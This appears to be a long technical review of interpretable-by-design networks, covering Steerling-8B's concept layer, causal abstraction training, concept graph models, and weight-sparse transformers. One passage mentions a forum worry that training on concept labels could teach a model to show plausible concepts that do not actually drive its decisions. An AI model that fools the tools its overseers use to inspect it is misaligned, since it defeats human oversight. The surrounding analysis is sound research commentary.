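Setting "animals" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged lowers the score to exactly 1.7. Only the output layer comes afterwards, so no later part can compensate for the change. Unlike in the toy network with a multiplication, the contributions also don't depend on the order in which one restores the parts. The probability of "dog" is less simple because it also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

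### An exact sum with many solutions

The sum is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual ε as whatever remains after subtracting k̂ and û from h. It would be just as exact if the concept activations were random numbers. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026), which sets out the architecture as a diagram, also describes Steerling as a residual model.

Guide Labs' earlier design was stricter. The formula in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) has no residual, so every prediction has to pass through the known and discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared 1-billion-weight versions with and without a residual, and kept the residual because the model lost too much capability without it.

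Setting "animals" to zero lowers the score only if the residual keeps its old value. If the software recalculates the residual from the original h after the edit, the residual rises from 0.5 to 2.3 and the score stays at 3.5.

Different combinations of concepts can also add up to the same hidden state. In two dimensions, let "pets" have the embedding (1, 0), "medicine" (0, 1) and "vets" (1, 1). A hidden state of (1, 1) could then be "vets" alone, or "pets" and "medicine" together. With about 135,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, Steerling-8B has many such alternatives, and the small networks that compute the activations select one. Each concept has its own activation, but the embeddings still have to share dimensions, even though Madsen and colleagues say that the design sidesteps superposition by giving each concept its own embedding. The discovered concepts are especially crowded because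 Guide Labs restricts all of their embeddings to the same 256 dimensions to reduce the number of weights.

### Guide Labs' conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of attribution, if its training makes five conditions hold:

1. **Nativeness.** The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement.** The explanation predicts how much an intervention will change a score, within a stated tolerance.
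3. **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates.
4. **Interpretation.** Each variable's description accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. **Coverage.** The variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

The definition is useful because it separates cause from meaning: an explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing a variable and still misname the variable. The concept layer meets the first two conditions by algebra, as long as an edit doesn't change the residual. Whether it meets the other three depends on what the model has learned. Madsen and colleagues also say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

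### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as the concepts' share of the total contributions from the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual, ignoring the signs of those totals. In the invented example, the known concepts contribute 2.2, the discovered one 0.8 and the residual 0.5, so the concepts' share is 3.0/3.5, or 86%. Steerling-8B's average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives the share as over 84%.

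These figures combine labelled concepts with unlabelled, discovered ones. In the example, the labelled concepts supply only 63%. The 100,000 discovered concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave out of h, so they are themselves a kind of remainder. Somebody still has to study each one to find out what it means, which is again post hoc explanation.

Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the known concepts contribute 5, the discovered concepts −4 and the residual 1, the concepts make up 90% of the absolute total, but the residual supplies half of the actual score of 2.

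Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the share, because it shows that performance on those tasks mostly doesn't depend on the residual. The test is fair because training randomly drops the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how well the model performs with only the labelled ones.

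### What the labels mean

Guide Labs built its concept library with a process called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form descriptions, producing about 500 million tags. Software then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model gave each remaining group a name. Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to apply the concepts to about 11 billion passages.

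Nine people tested a sample of 100 concepts by looking at the words most characteristic of the passages with each label. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, people rated several possible names for each of 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

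This test compares the names with the labelled text, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts in the same sense. To test this, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens whose scores each concept's embedding raises most and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5.

The labels also apply to whole passages, not individual tokens. During training, the model estimates the probability that a concept occurs at least once in a passage. With activations of 0.5 and 0.6 on two tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Raising either activation increases the probability, so the labels don't indicate which token expresses the concept. Guide Labs reports contributions for whole passages, and reading them token by token means relying on positions that were not checked against labels.

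### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when an activation carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Suppose its activation is 0.8 in sports reports about men and 0.7 in those about women, and that each unit of activation adds 10 to the score for "he". The difference of 0.1 makes the score for "he" higher by 1 in the reports about men. The attribution is numerically correct, but a reader would think that sport, not gender, had made the difference.

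Leakage can arise because training rewards the model for predicting the missing words. Unlike a label of exactly 0 or 1, a fractional activation can hold extra information that helps with this prediction. Koh and colleagues avoided the problem by training the two steps separately and giving the second step the true labels. Guide Labs uses the true labels at the start of training, then gradually lets the model use its own activations, up to half of the time in the main training run and more often in the next stage.

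In the main run, Madsen and colleagues let the model use its own activations at most half of the time, a limit they chose after tests on models with 1 billion weights. When the test models exceeded that limit, their embeddings matched their names less well, and capability didn't improve. Leakage would produce this result, although the match with names is only an indirect measure of leakage. In the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the known and discovered concepts also began to carry overlapping information, which Madsen and colleagues attribute partly to the model's greater reliance on its own activations.

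One could test the finished model more directly by replacing its activations with the true labels. The model was trained with both, so if the true labels made its predictions worse, the activations would probably be carrying information other than the labels.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects to training on concept labels at all. It calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", an informal name for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to display plausible concepts that have no causal effect on its decisions.

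Guide Labs' general argument for labels is that without them, nothing leads a model to organise its representations around categories that people recognise. The architecture also partly answers the objection, because a concept with a non-zero contribution does change the score. But the backbone (all the transformer layers before the concept module) may have selected "dog" before the module receives h. "Animals" could then be active because "dog" was already selected, and removing "animals" would still lower the score by 1.8.

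### The layers below

The exact account of "dog" goes back only as far as an activation of 0.9 for "animals". Many layers of attention heads and MLPs determine that activation, and the concept module explains none of them. About 96% of Steerling-8B's weights lie outside the module, most of them in the backbone. Those layers are as hard to trace as the layers of any other transformer because of self-repair, superposition and the number of paths. The module also computes all its concepts in parallel from h, so the account has no chain in which one concept causes another.

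Ismail and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to trace how input tokens influence concept activations, then calculate the concepts' effect on the output algebraically. The first step might show that the token "vet" raised the activation of the concept "animals", but not which layers were involved or what they computed. The link from tokens to concepts is less certain than the link from concepts to output, because it depends on the attribution method.

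Guide Labs has a better baseline for removing input tokens than most developers. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens and writes by filling in masks in blocks of 64 positions. The mask therefore has a learned meaning, "no information here", whereas an ordinary language model may behave unpredictably when given a blank. Madsen and colleagues define a token's contribution as the score with the token present minus the score with the mask in its place.

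However, they calculate the contributions with Integrated Gradients, along a line from the mask to the token. If one token moves along the line while the others stay fixed, the result equals the effect of removing that token, apart from rounding. If all the tokens move together, as in the usual form of the method, the two can differ. For example, if the score is x1 × x2 and both inputs go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2, but removing either one lowers the score by 1.

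Training presents the model with masks and real tokens but not with blends of the two, so only the ends of the line clearly meet Madsen and colleagues' own condition of validity. Yet they also say that training has covered the states along the line.

The third kind of attribution finds training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not causation, since showing that a passage influenced the model would require estimating how the model would have turned out without it. Guide Labs was less careful in its release announcement, which referred to the training data that "drove the output". The similarity is also measured indirectly, because the searchable index contains representations from the separate model that labelled the training text, and another small network translates Steerling-8B's representations into that form. The retrieved passages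 may help someone check a fact, but they don't show where the model learned it.

### Cost and scale

The concept module contains 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. It grows more slowly than the backbone as models get larger, so with the same library it would make up less than 1% of the largest models. Labelling the training text takes additional work, which the 4% doesn't measure. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's scores are within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on the scores.

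Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the module. These included diffusion models and ordinary next-word models, and the amount of computation varied about a thousandfold. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how quickly models improve with more computation. The smallest models make this hard to judge, because the module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model. The researchers acknowledge that this raises the smallest models' error and makes improvement with more computation look faster.

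They also measured how four interpretability scores changed with scale, and all four improved. They then used the smaller diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's scores in two ways, once from computation alone and once from the number of weights and the amount of data.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from weights and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
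| Overlap between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share carried by concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between embeddings and names, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Most of the predictions were close. The overlap was better than the first prediction but about two and a half times as high as the second, which fits the smaller models more closely. So Madsen and colleagues' claim that the overlap was better than predicted is true only of the first prediction.

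All four scores concern the concept layer, so they don't show that the backbone becomes easier to trace as models grow.

### Steering as a test

If concepts drive what the model writes, changing them should change the text in predictable ways. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable control requires a model designed for it. Madsen and colleagues tested steering late in Steerling-8B's main training run by adding the embeddings of 72 concepts, one at a time, to the backbone's hidden states. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2. Steering produced text that expressed the intended concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt did (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 compared with 1.59).

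For roughly a third of the less common concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. They think this happened because the model never encountered such changes in training, so they added a steering phase to the next stage. The architecture may also contribute, because the module detects a concept with one set of weights and writes it into the output with another. Adding the written direction to h therefore may not trigger the detector. If the activation stays at zero, any effect on the text must come through other concepts or the residual, and will be attributed to them instead.

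Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested steering on medical triage, which means spotting patients who need urgent attention. They gave 400 short cases to Steerling-8B, of which 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. They counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, then fixed those activations at values from 0 to 1.

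In the physician-written cases, Steerling-8B initially detected 47 hazards and missed 85. The setting that Basu and colleagues report as best corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. The same setting with random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84), so the chosen concepts worked no better than random ones.

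Basu and colleagues used the February 2026 release, which Guide Labs describes as a base model, meaning it hasn't been further trained to follow instructions. Its 1.35 trillion training tokens match the total for the main run and the next stage, so it is probably a later version than the one in Guide Labs' own steering test. Basu and colleagues say that the model's 33,732 concepts are medical, but Guide Labs describes a general library of the same size, in which 8% of the concepts are medical.

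The base model could barely do the task. It raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so there was little ability for steering to restore.

The reported best setting was also a very small intervention, because it fixed the chosen concepts at 0 when their average activation was already only about 0.05. Yet 42 answers changed. Much of this may be due to chance, because the baseline runs picked words partly at random, and the paper mentions turning off this randomness only for some of its experiments on another model. Rerunning Steerling-8B without steering would have shown how many answers change by chance, but the paper reports no such control.

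Basu and colleagues explain the failure differently. They found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute almost nothing. But with 33,732 concepts, about 27 would still be above 0.01 in an average case, which seems reasonable for a short message. They also looked only at the known concepts, so their result is compatible with Guide Labs' figure of 84%, much of which could come from the discovered concepts.

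The researchers also tried a more realistic change, using higher activations taken from successful detections. This didn't help either, since it corrected 19 misses but lost 24 detections.

The algebra of the last step predicts how one token's score changes when everything else stays the same. The failure doesn't contradict that algebra, because Basu and colleagues changed the concepts throughout replies of up to 300 tokens, and every new token went back through the backbone. But the result counts against treating a list of concepts as the model's reasons. If "drug interactions" were the model's reason for recommending a doctor, changing that concept should affect the recommendation more than changing a random one.

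Basu and colleagues had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model without a concept layer. They calculated the average difference between its hidden states for detected and missed hazards, then added that difference to its hidden states as it wrote. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. This probably overstates how well the steering works, because they calculated the difference from the same cases they used to test it. Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, so comparing it with Steerling doesn't show which design is easier to steer. A fairer comparison would use a task that both models can do, switch off random word choice, and test the steering on new cases.

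## Networks trained to follow an explicit causal graph

Steerling-8B computes all its concepts in parallel, so no concept causes another. Other researchers start from a causal graph, a set of named variables with arrows from causes to effects, and train a network whose internal steps match it. If training succeeds, the graph explains several successive steps of the computation and correctly predicts the results of interventions on the network.

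### Matching interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a. Both procedures always give the right total, so checking totals can't show which one the network follows, but interventions can. The first procedure has the causal model s = a + b, then y = s + c. This high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. Some group of neurons must correspond to s, so that changing s in the model and making the matching change to those neurons always lead to the same output.

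Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method called interchange intervention training. For the sum, it would work as follows:

1. Write down the causal model, here s = a + b and y = s + c.
2. Reserve some neurons in a hidden layer for s.
3. Run the network on a second input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the reserved neurons' activations.
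4. Run it on a first input, such as (1, 2, 3), with the recorded activations in place of its own, as in activation patching.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's. With s = 9 from the second input and c = 3 from the first, the model gives 12, so adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to 12.

If the reserved neurons hold only a, the network outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they hold the whole total and later layers rely on it, the output is 15. If another group of neurons keeps a backup copy of a + b, the output may stay at 6. If later layers use the extra information or the backup copy, the output after a swap is wrong, so training discourages both leakage and self-repair for this variable.

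If the penalty is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. In practice, training doesn't reduce the penalty to zero, so Geiger and colleagues also measure the share of swaps that produce the output the causal model predicts. They call this interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

Their smallest example is a network with two neurons that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It is right on all four possible inputs but wrong on 6 of the 32 possible swaps. Each neuron is meant to carry only one input, which has a weight of 0.45 or 0.5, but it also gives the other input a weight of 0.05. The network outputs "true" when the neurons add up to more than 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, which is above 1 only because of the small extra weights. A swap can remove one or both of these extra amounts,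 which lowers the sum to 1 or 0.95 and makes the network wrongly output "false". A single training update enlarged the main weights and corrected all six swaps.

Swaps can put a network in states that no input produces. Madsen and colleagues require that a network be trained for such states, and interchange intervention training does this directly, at least for the kinds of swap it includes.

### Three case studies

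Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks and compared it with two other ways of using the same causal model. Multi-task training trains small classifiers to predict the model's variables from the reserved neurons, and adjusts the network to make those predictions more accurate. Data augmentation swaps parts of the inputs instead of internal activations and uses the causal model to label the new inputs.

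The first task, MNIST-PVR, shows four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6 and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The test images include certain digits in positions where they never appear in the training images. The network was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the researchers reserved one quarter of an early layer for each digit. These are the results on the test images, in per cent.

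| Training method | Right answers | Swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange, same quarter only | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Interchange, between any quarters | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |

When swaps stayed within the same quarter, the network reached a swap accuracy of 99.47% in training but only 16.88% in testing. It needed swaps between quarters to learn that a 2 means the same thing wherever it appears. A high score on training swaps is therefore poor evidence that a network follows the causal model in general.

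Geiger and colleagues conclude that their best network has an interpretable structure beneath its apparently opaque dynamics. This is generous, because the reserved neurons come straight after the first pooling step, near the start of the network. Each quarter of that layer lies directly above its digit, so swapping quarters is much like swapping digits in the picture. The result shows that the output depends on each quarter in the right way, but the causal model doesn't describe how the later layers, which make up most of the network, recognise a digit or follow the pointer. Reserving neurons closer to the output didn't work.

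The second task, ReaSCAN, involves more steps. The network reads a command and a map, then produces the actions that take an agent to the right object. The causal model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, calculates its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, and chooses the actions. The researchers reserved 25 neurons for each property and 50 for each distance.

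For objects with new combinations involving size, ordinary training gave exactly the right actions 41.67% of the time. Interchange training raised this to 65.65%, and adding multi-task training raised it to 74.84%, with a swap accuracy of 75.34%. For action sequences of new lengths, the combined method gave the right actions only 25.82% of the time, and its swap accuracy was 8.49%. The causal model therefore described the network poorly on those sequences, although the researchers had trained the network to follow it.

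In the third task, MQNLI, a network has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used BERT, a language model with 12 transformer layers, and a single intermediate variable for the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". When they placed this variable in layer 6 or later, accuracy and swap accuracy were both close to 100%. Results were worse when they placed it in the first few layers.

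Data augmentation also gave nearly perfect answers on MQNLI, but very low swap accuracy. A causal model can therefore describe one network but not another with the same architecture and almost the same answers. The causal model of BERT still has only one internal variable, so it divides the network into two stretches of several layers and leaves both unexplained.

### Concepts that cause one another

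Geiger and colleagues wrote their causal models by hand. *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 as *Causal Concept Graph Models*, describes a design that can learn the graph from labelled data. As in a concept bottleneck, the variables are concepts that people have named, but here concepts can cause one another, and the final answer is another variable in the graph.

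The network learns one weight for every ordered pair of concepts, along with its other parameters. A threshold deletes weak arrows, and a penalty discourages loops. Alternatively, researchers can run a separate causal discovery algorithm on the labels and fix the resulting graph before training.

During training, the network keeps two copies of each concept and predicts the first copy from the second copies of the other concepts. This lets it learn all the arrows between concepts at once, before their causal order is fixed. The second copies take their values from the true labels, which reduces leakage. After training, the software links the arrows into chains of causes and effects.

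Suppose the graph runs from smoking to health problems to an insurance premium. Changing "smoking" to "no" makes the network recalculate health problems and then the premium. An ordinary concept bottleneck would leave its estimate of health problems unchanged. If someone sets "health problems" by hand, the software deletes the arrow from smoking to health problems. Smoking keeps its old value, and changing it no longer affects the premium unless the graph has another path from smoking to the premium.

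Dominici and colleagues report accuracy averaged over all the variables, including the final answer. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a network with a learnt graph scored 93.32%, an ordinary network 94.85% and a standard concept bottleneck 92.17%. On CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, the scores in the same order were 78.23%, 79.55% and 79.00%. The network with a learnt graph was less accurate than the ordinary network by 1.53 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.32 on CelebA. These gaps are small, but slightly larger than the one percentage point the researchers give as an example of competitive performance.

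The graph also makes corrections more useful. On CelebA, correcting about seven concepts raised accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 points. Standard bottlenecks needed all their concepts corrected for a similar gain. Correcting a cause improved the network's estimates of the effects, which is good evidence that the network uses the graph's arrows.

Another experiment tested whether one concept still affected another after the researchers had fixed the variables on every path between them. The remaining effect was exactly zero in all four datasets. In standard bottlenecks, the same procedure left about 98% to 100% of the effect. The zero confirms that the software works as designed, but it follows from the network's structure, since a change in the first concept has no path left to the second.

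The wiring is less restrictive than the graph suggests because every concept also receives its own signal from the image. Dominici and colleagues propose checking whether two variables are independent by looking for a path between them. If a graph has no path from "gender" to "doctor", changing the "gender" variable can't change "doctor", but the image signal for "doctor" can still carry information about gender. The check would miss the kind of bias the researchers want to find.

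Each concept also passes on more than a yes or no. The network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the concept's value. Setting "heavy makeup" to "yes" therefore passes on different numbers for different photographs, and those numbers may include information unrelated to makeup.

One of the published examples is also hard to reconcile with the published graph. Dominici and colleagues report that the network predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive", but in their table of hypothetical changes, setting "wearing lipstick" to "yes" changes "not attractive" to "attractive". An effect can't change its own cause in a graph without loops, so the two results can't both describe the same graph. They may come from separately trained networks, which would mean that the direction of the arrow differs between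 networks.

### A graph that only describes

In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) attach a graph to every level of an image classifier. Their system, ExplaiNet, modifies a conventional convolutional network to amplify the strongest neurons at each position the most. It multiplies each activation by 1 plus its softmax share, so activations of 2, 1 and 0 become about 3.3, 1.2 and 0.

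To build the graph, the system ranks the neurons that respond most strongly at each position. An algorithm that molecular biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA then groups similar rankings into a small vocabulary of motifs. The researchers run new images through the trained network and count how often motifs at one level occur with motifs at the next. A simple probabilistic classifier uses these counts to predict which class the network will choose.

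Deleting the whole graph would leave every one of the network's predictions unchanged. Activations of (2, 1, 0) and (9, 1, 0) have the same ranking, but the next layer receives the activations themselves and can respond differently to each. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras label the classifier a black box in their overview of the system, so the accuracy of its predictions is not evidence for the explanations.

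Part of the graph corresponds to real causes, because an arrow can join two patches only if the first can influence the second in the convolutional network. But the probabilities come from observing which motifs occur together. If wheels and roads usually appear in the same photographs, the graph can link a road motif to "car" even if roads don't affect the network's output.

The researchers describe two measures of fidelity. The first, taken from earlier research, is how often the graph and the network choose the same class. The second, which they introduce, is how often the graph correctly predicts a motif from the motifs at the previous level. Both could be high for the road motif even if it didn't affect the network's answer. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change the activations that produce the motif and see whether the network became less likely to answer "car".

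### When the mapping can be anything

Interchange training reserves neurons for each variable. In an existing network, a researcher has to find the variables, which may be spread over many neurons. A common method is to learn an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between two runs and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the effects of the swaps match the causal model, while the network's weights stay fixed.

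Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm that solves a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
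- Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The sum of three numbers, a + b + c, shows roughly how such a map can make a false claim look correct. Suppose the network adds b and c first, but a researcher wants to show that it computes s = a + b. Each input produces unique activations, so the map can identify the second input, (4, 5, 6), and calculate s = 9 itself. After the swap, the new set of numbers contains s = 9 and everything about the first input, (1, 2, 3). The map then only has to convert this combination into activations that make the network output 9 + 3 = 12, and such activations exist because the network can output 12. Every swap gives the predicted result, although the network never computed a + b.

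Sutter and colleagues also found maps like this in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the algorithm's intermediate variables fitted the first layers of a small trained network much better than the third. With more flexible maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible map still reached a swap accuracy of more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

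They then used the Mary and John task on Pythia, a family of language models. Only the two larger models they tested had learnt the task, yet flexible maps achieved perfect swap accuracy on models of every size before training, when the models' weights were still random. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes the network can do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did.

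That result seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Other research has found that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. A researcher who restricts the map may therefore overlook some of what the network does, while one who allows a flexible map risks attributing the map's computation to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

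The objection is limited because the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. The learnt map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. For one of the three algorithms on the matching task, even the flexible map reached only about 50%, probably because it was too small. Testing swaps on substantially new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, though it doesn't settle how flexible a map should be.

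The theorem does not apply when the mapping is fixed in advance. In interchange training, each variable has its own neurons and there is no separate map to do the calculation, so the network's own weights must produce the right output after a swap. Passing this test is informative because networks can fail it, as the ordinary ResNet18 did on most test swaps.

Fixing the mapping moves the flexibility into the network's weights, which can still overfit the swaps used in training, as ResNet18 did when swaps stayed within the same quarter. A fixed mapping also doesn't make the explanation unique, since a different causal model may fit other neurons in the same network, much as several circuits can compute XOR. This matters less to a designer than to someone studying a finished network, because the designer wants to know whether the network follows the chosen graph and can test that with swaps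 on new inputs.

### Joining the parts together

Tull and colleagues describe a model as a diagram of boxes (processes) joined by wires (variables). They distinguish two kinds of interpretation. An abstract interpretation names a part of the diagram, for example by saying that a variable represents brightness. A concrete interpretation gives meaning to particular values, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. A model can have both for some of its parts and neither for others.

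This suggests that explanations of separate parts combine into an explanation of the whole under three conditions. The diagram has to show how the network actually computes its output, each box needs an explanation, and a variable has to mean the same thing when it leaves one box and when it enters the next. If a wire's values also carry information that its name doesn't cover, the explanations of the boxes at either end can each look right separately but be wrong together.

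ReaSCAN comes closest to a chain of this kind, but Geiger and colleagues reserved neurons for the object's properties and its distances from the agent, and none for its position, which comes in between. They also swapped one variable at a time and looked only at the final actions. To test the chain, a researcher could use path patching to send a change in an object's size only through the distances. If the actions then changed as the causal model predicts, size would be acting through distance.

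For models that meet these conditions, Tull and colleagues set out three kinds of explanation. A no-influence argument shows that one variable can't affect another because no path joins them. Diagram surgery means replacing part of the diagram and working out the consequences, and ordinary interventions are a special case of it. A rewrite explanation uses known equations between parts. For example, if turning an image upside down twice is known to change nothing, one can delete both steps from the diagram without changing the output.

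Each argument is only as reliable as the diagram. If a diagram of a concept graph leaves out the image signals, a no-influence argument won't account for any information about gender that those signals carry to "doctor".

### Finding the right graph

All of these methods need a causal graph. Geiger and colleagues could write theirs because they chose tasks with known solutions. Their causal model of MNIST-PVR solves the whole task except for recognising the digits. Nobody can write a comparable model for summarising a contract or answering a medical question.

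Learning the graph from data requires labels for every concept, and Dominici and colleagues warn that missing or noisy labels may lead to poor graphs. It can also take a lot of computation, and their separate causal discovery algorithm already needed too much for CIFAR-10. Steerling-8B's library of 33,732 concepts would allow more than 1.1 billion arrows, compared with 90 for ten concepts.

Labels alone are also weak evidence for the direction of an arrow. Dominici and colleagues set the starting weight of an arrow from concept i to concept j to the conditional entropy of i given j, which measures how uncertain i remains once j is known. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs wear lipstick, a fifth wear heavy makeup, and everyone with heavy makeup also wears lipstick. The arrow from lipstick to makeup starts at 0.76 bits and the reverse arrow at 0.49. The difference between the starting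 weights of an arrow and its reverse always equals the difference between the two concepts' own entropies, so the stronger arrow starts from whichever concept divides the photographs more evenly, whether or not it is the cause. Training can change which arrow is stronger, but it rewards accurate predictions, and each concept can help predict the other.

Whether this matters depends on what the graph is for. Dominici and colleagues want it to describe how the network reaches its answer, not how the world works. In their example, a network infers smoking from lung cancer, then a heart attack from smoking. Removing "lung cancer" would lower the network's estimate of smoking, and then of heart attack risk. The graph would correctly explain the prediction, but treating a patient's lung cancer wouldn't change whether the patient had smoked.

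De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ignoring real causes makes networks less reliable under new conditions and fairness constraints harder to impose. They therefore arrange the concepts according to a model of causes in the world. Testing the network can't show whether that model is right. If the model says that lung cancer causes smoking, a network that follows it perfectly will still pass every swap test.

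## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Weight-sparse transformers need neither a causal graph nor concept labels. Their designers limit only how many connections the network may keep, then study what it learns. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained this way at OpenAI. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A connection with a weight of zero can't carry an effect, so there are only a few connections to check when tracing what influenced a neuron.

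### Training and pruning

The models are mostly ordinary transformers, trained to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

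Designers can therefore add neurons without adding connections. Superposition needs several connections per feature, so when a model has many neurons but few connections, training should tend to give each feature its own neuron.

One part of the network stays dense. It is a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based only on the latest token. Anyone can read the table directly, and because of it the sparse layers don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

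Gao and colleagues define a node as a single MLP neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual stream channel at the point where a sublayer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

They looked for circuits on 20 small tasks, in each of which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. Their pruning method freezes the model's weights, gives every node a switch, and learns which switches to turn off, with penalties for wrong answers and for each node left on. A node that is switched off is mean-ablated, meaning its activation is replaced with its average over the training text. They aimed for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

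At the same task loss, circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted its training text about equally well. The comparison somewhat favours sparse models, because the researchers mainly measure a circuit's size in edges. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them by definition. But a person tracing a cause has to read those edges, so having fewer of them is a real advantage.

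Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient for a task. To check that it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged performance.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

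### Closing a string

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token, so `("` and `('` are different tokens. After `print("hello`, the right continuation is `")`.

The circuit for this task also needs an attention head. At each position, a head computes a query, and at each earlier position a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. The circuit works as follows:

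1. The embedding of the opening token writes to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read it. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for double and negative for single.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It therefore attends to the opening token and copies the type of quotation mark to the current position.
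4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing token.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query is 1 and the key is 8 at the opening token and 0 at the other nine tokens. The opening token then gets 99.7% of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.997 or −0.997, respectively.

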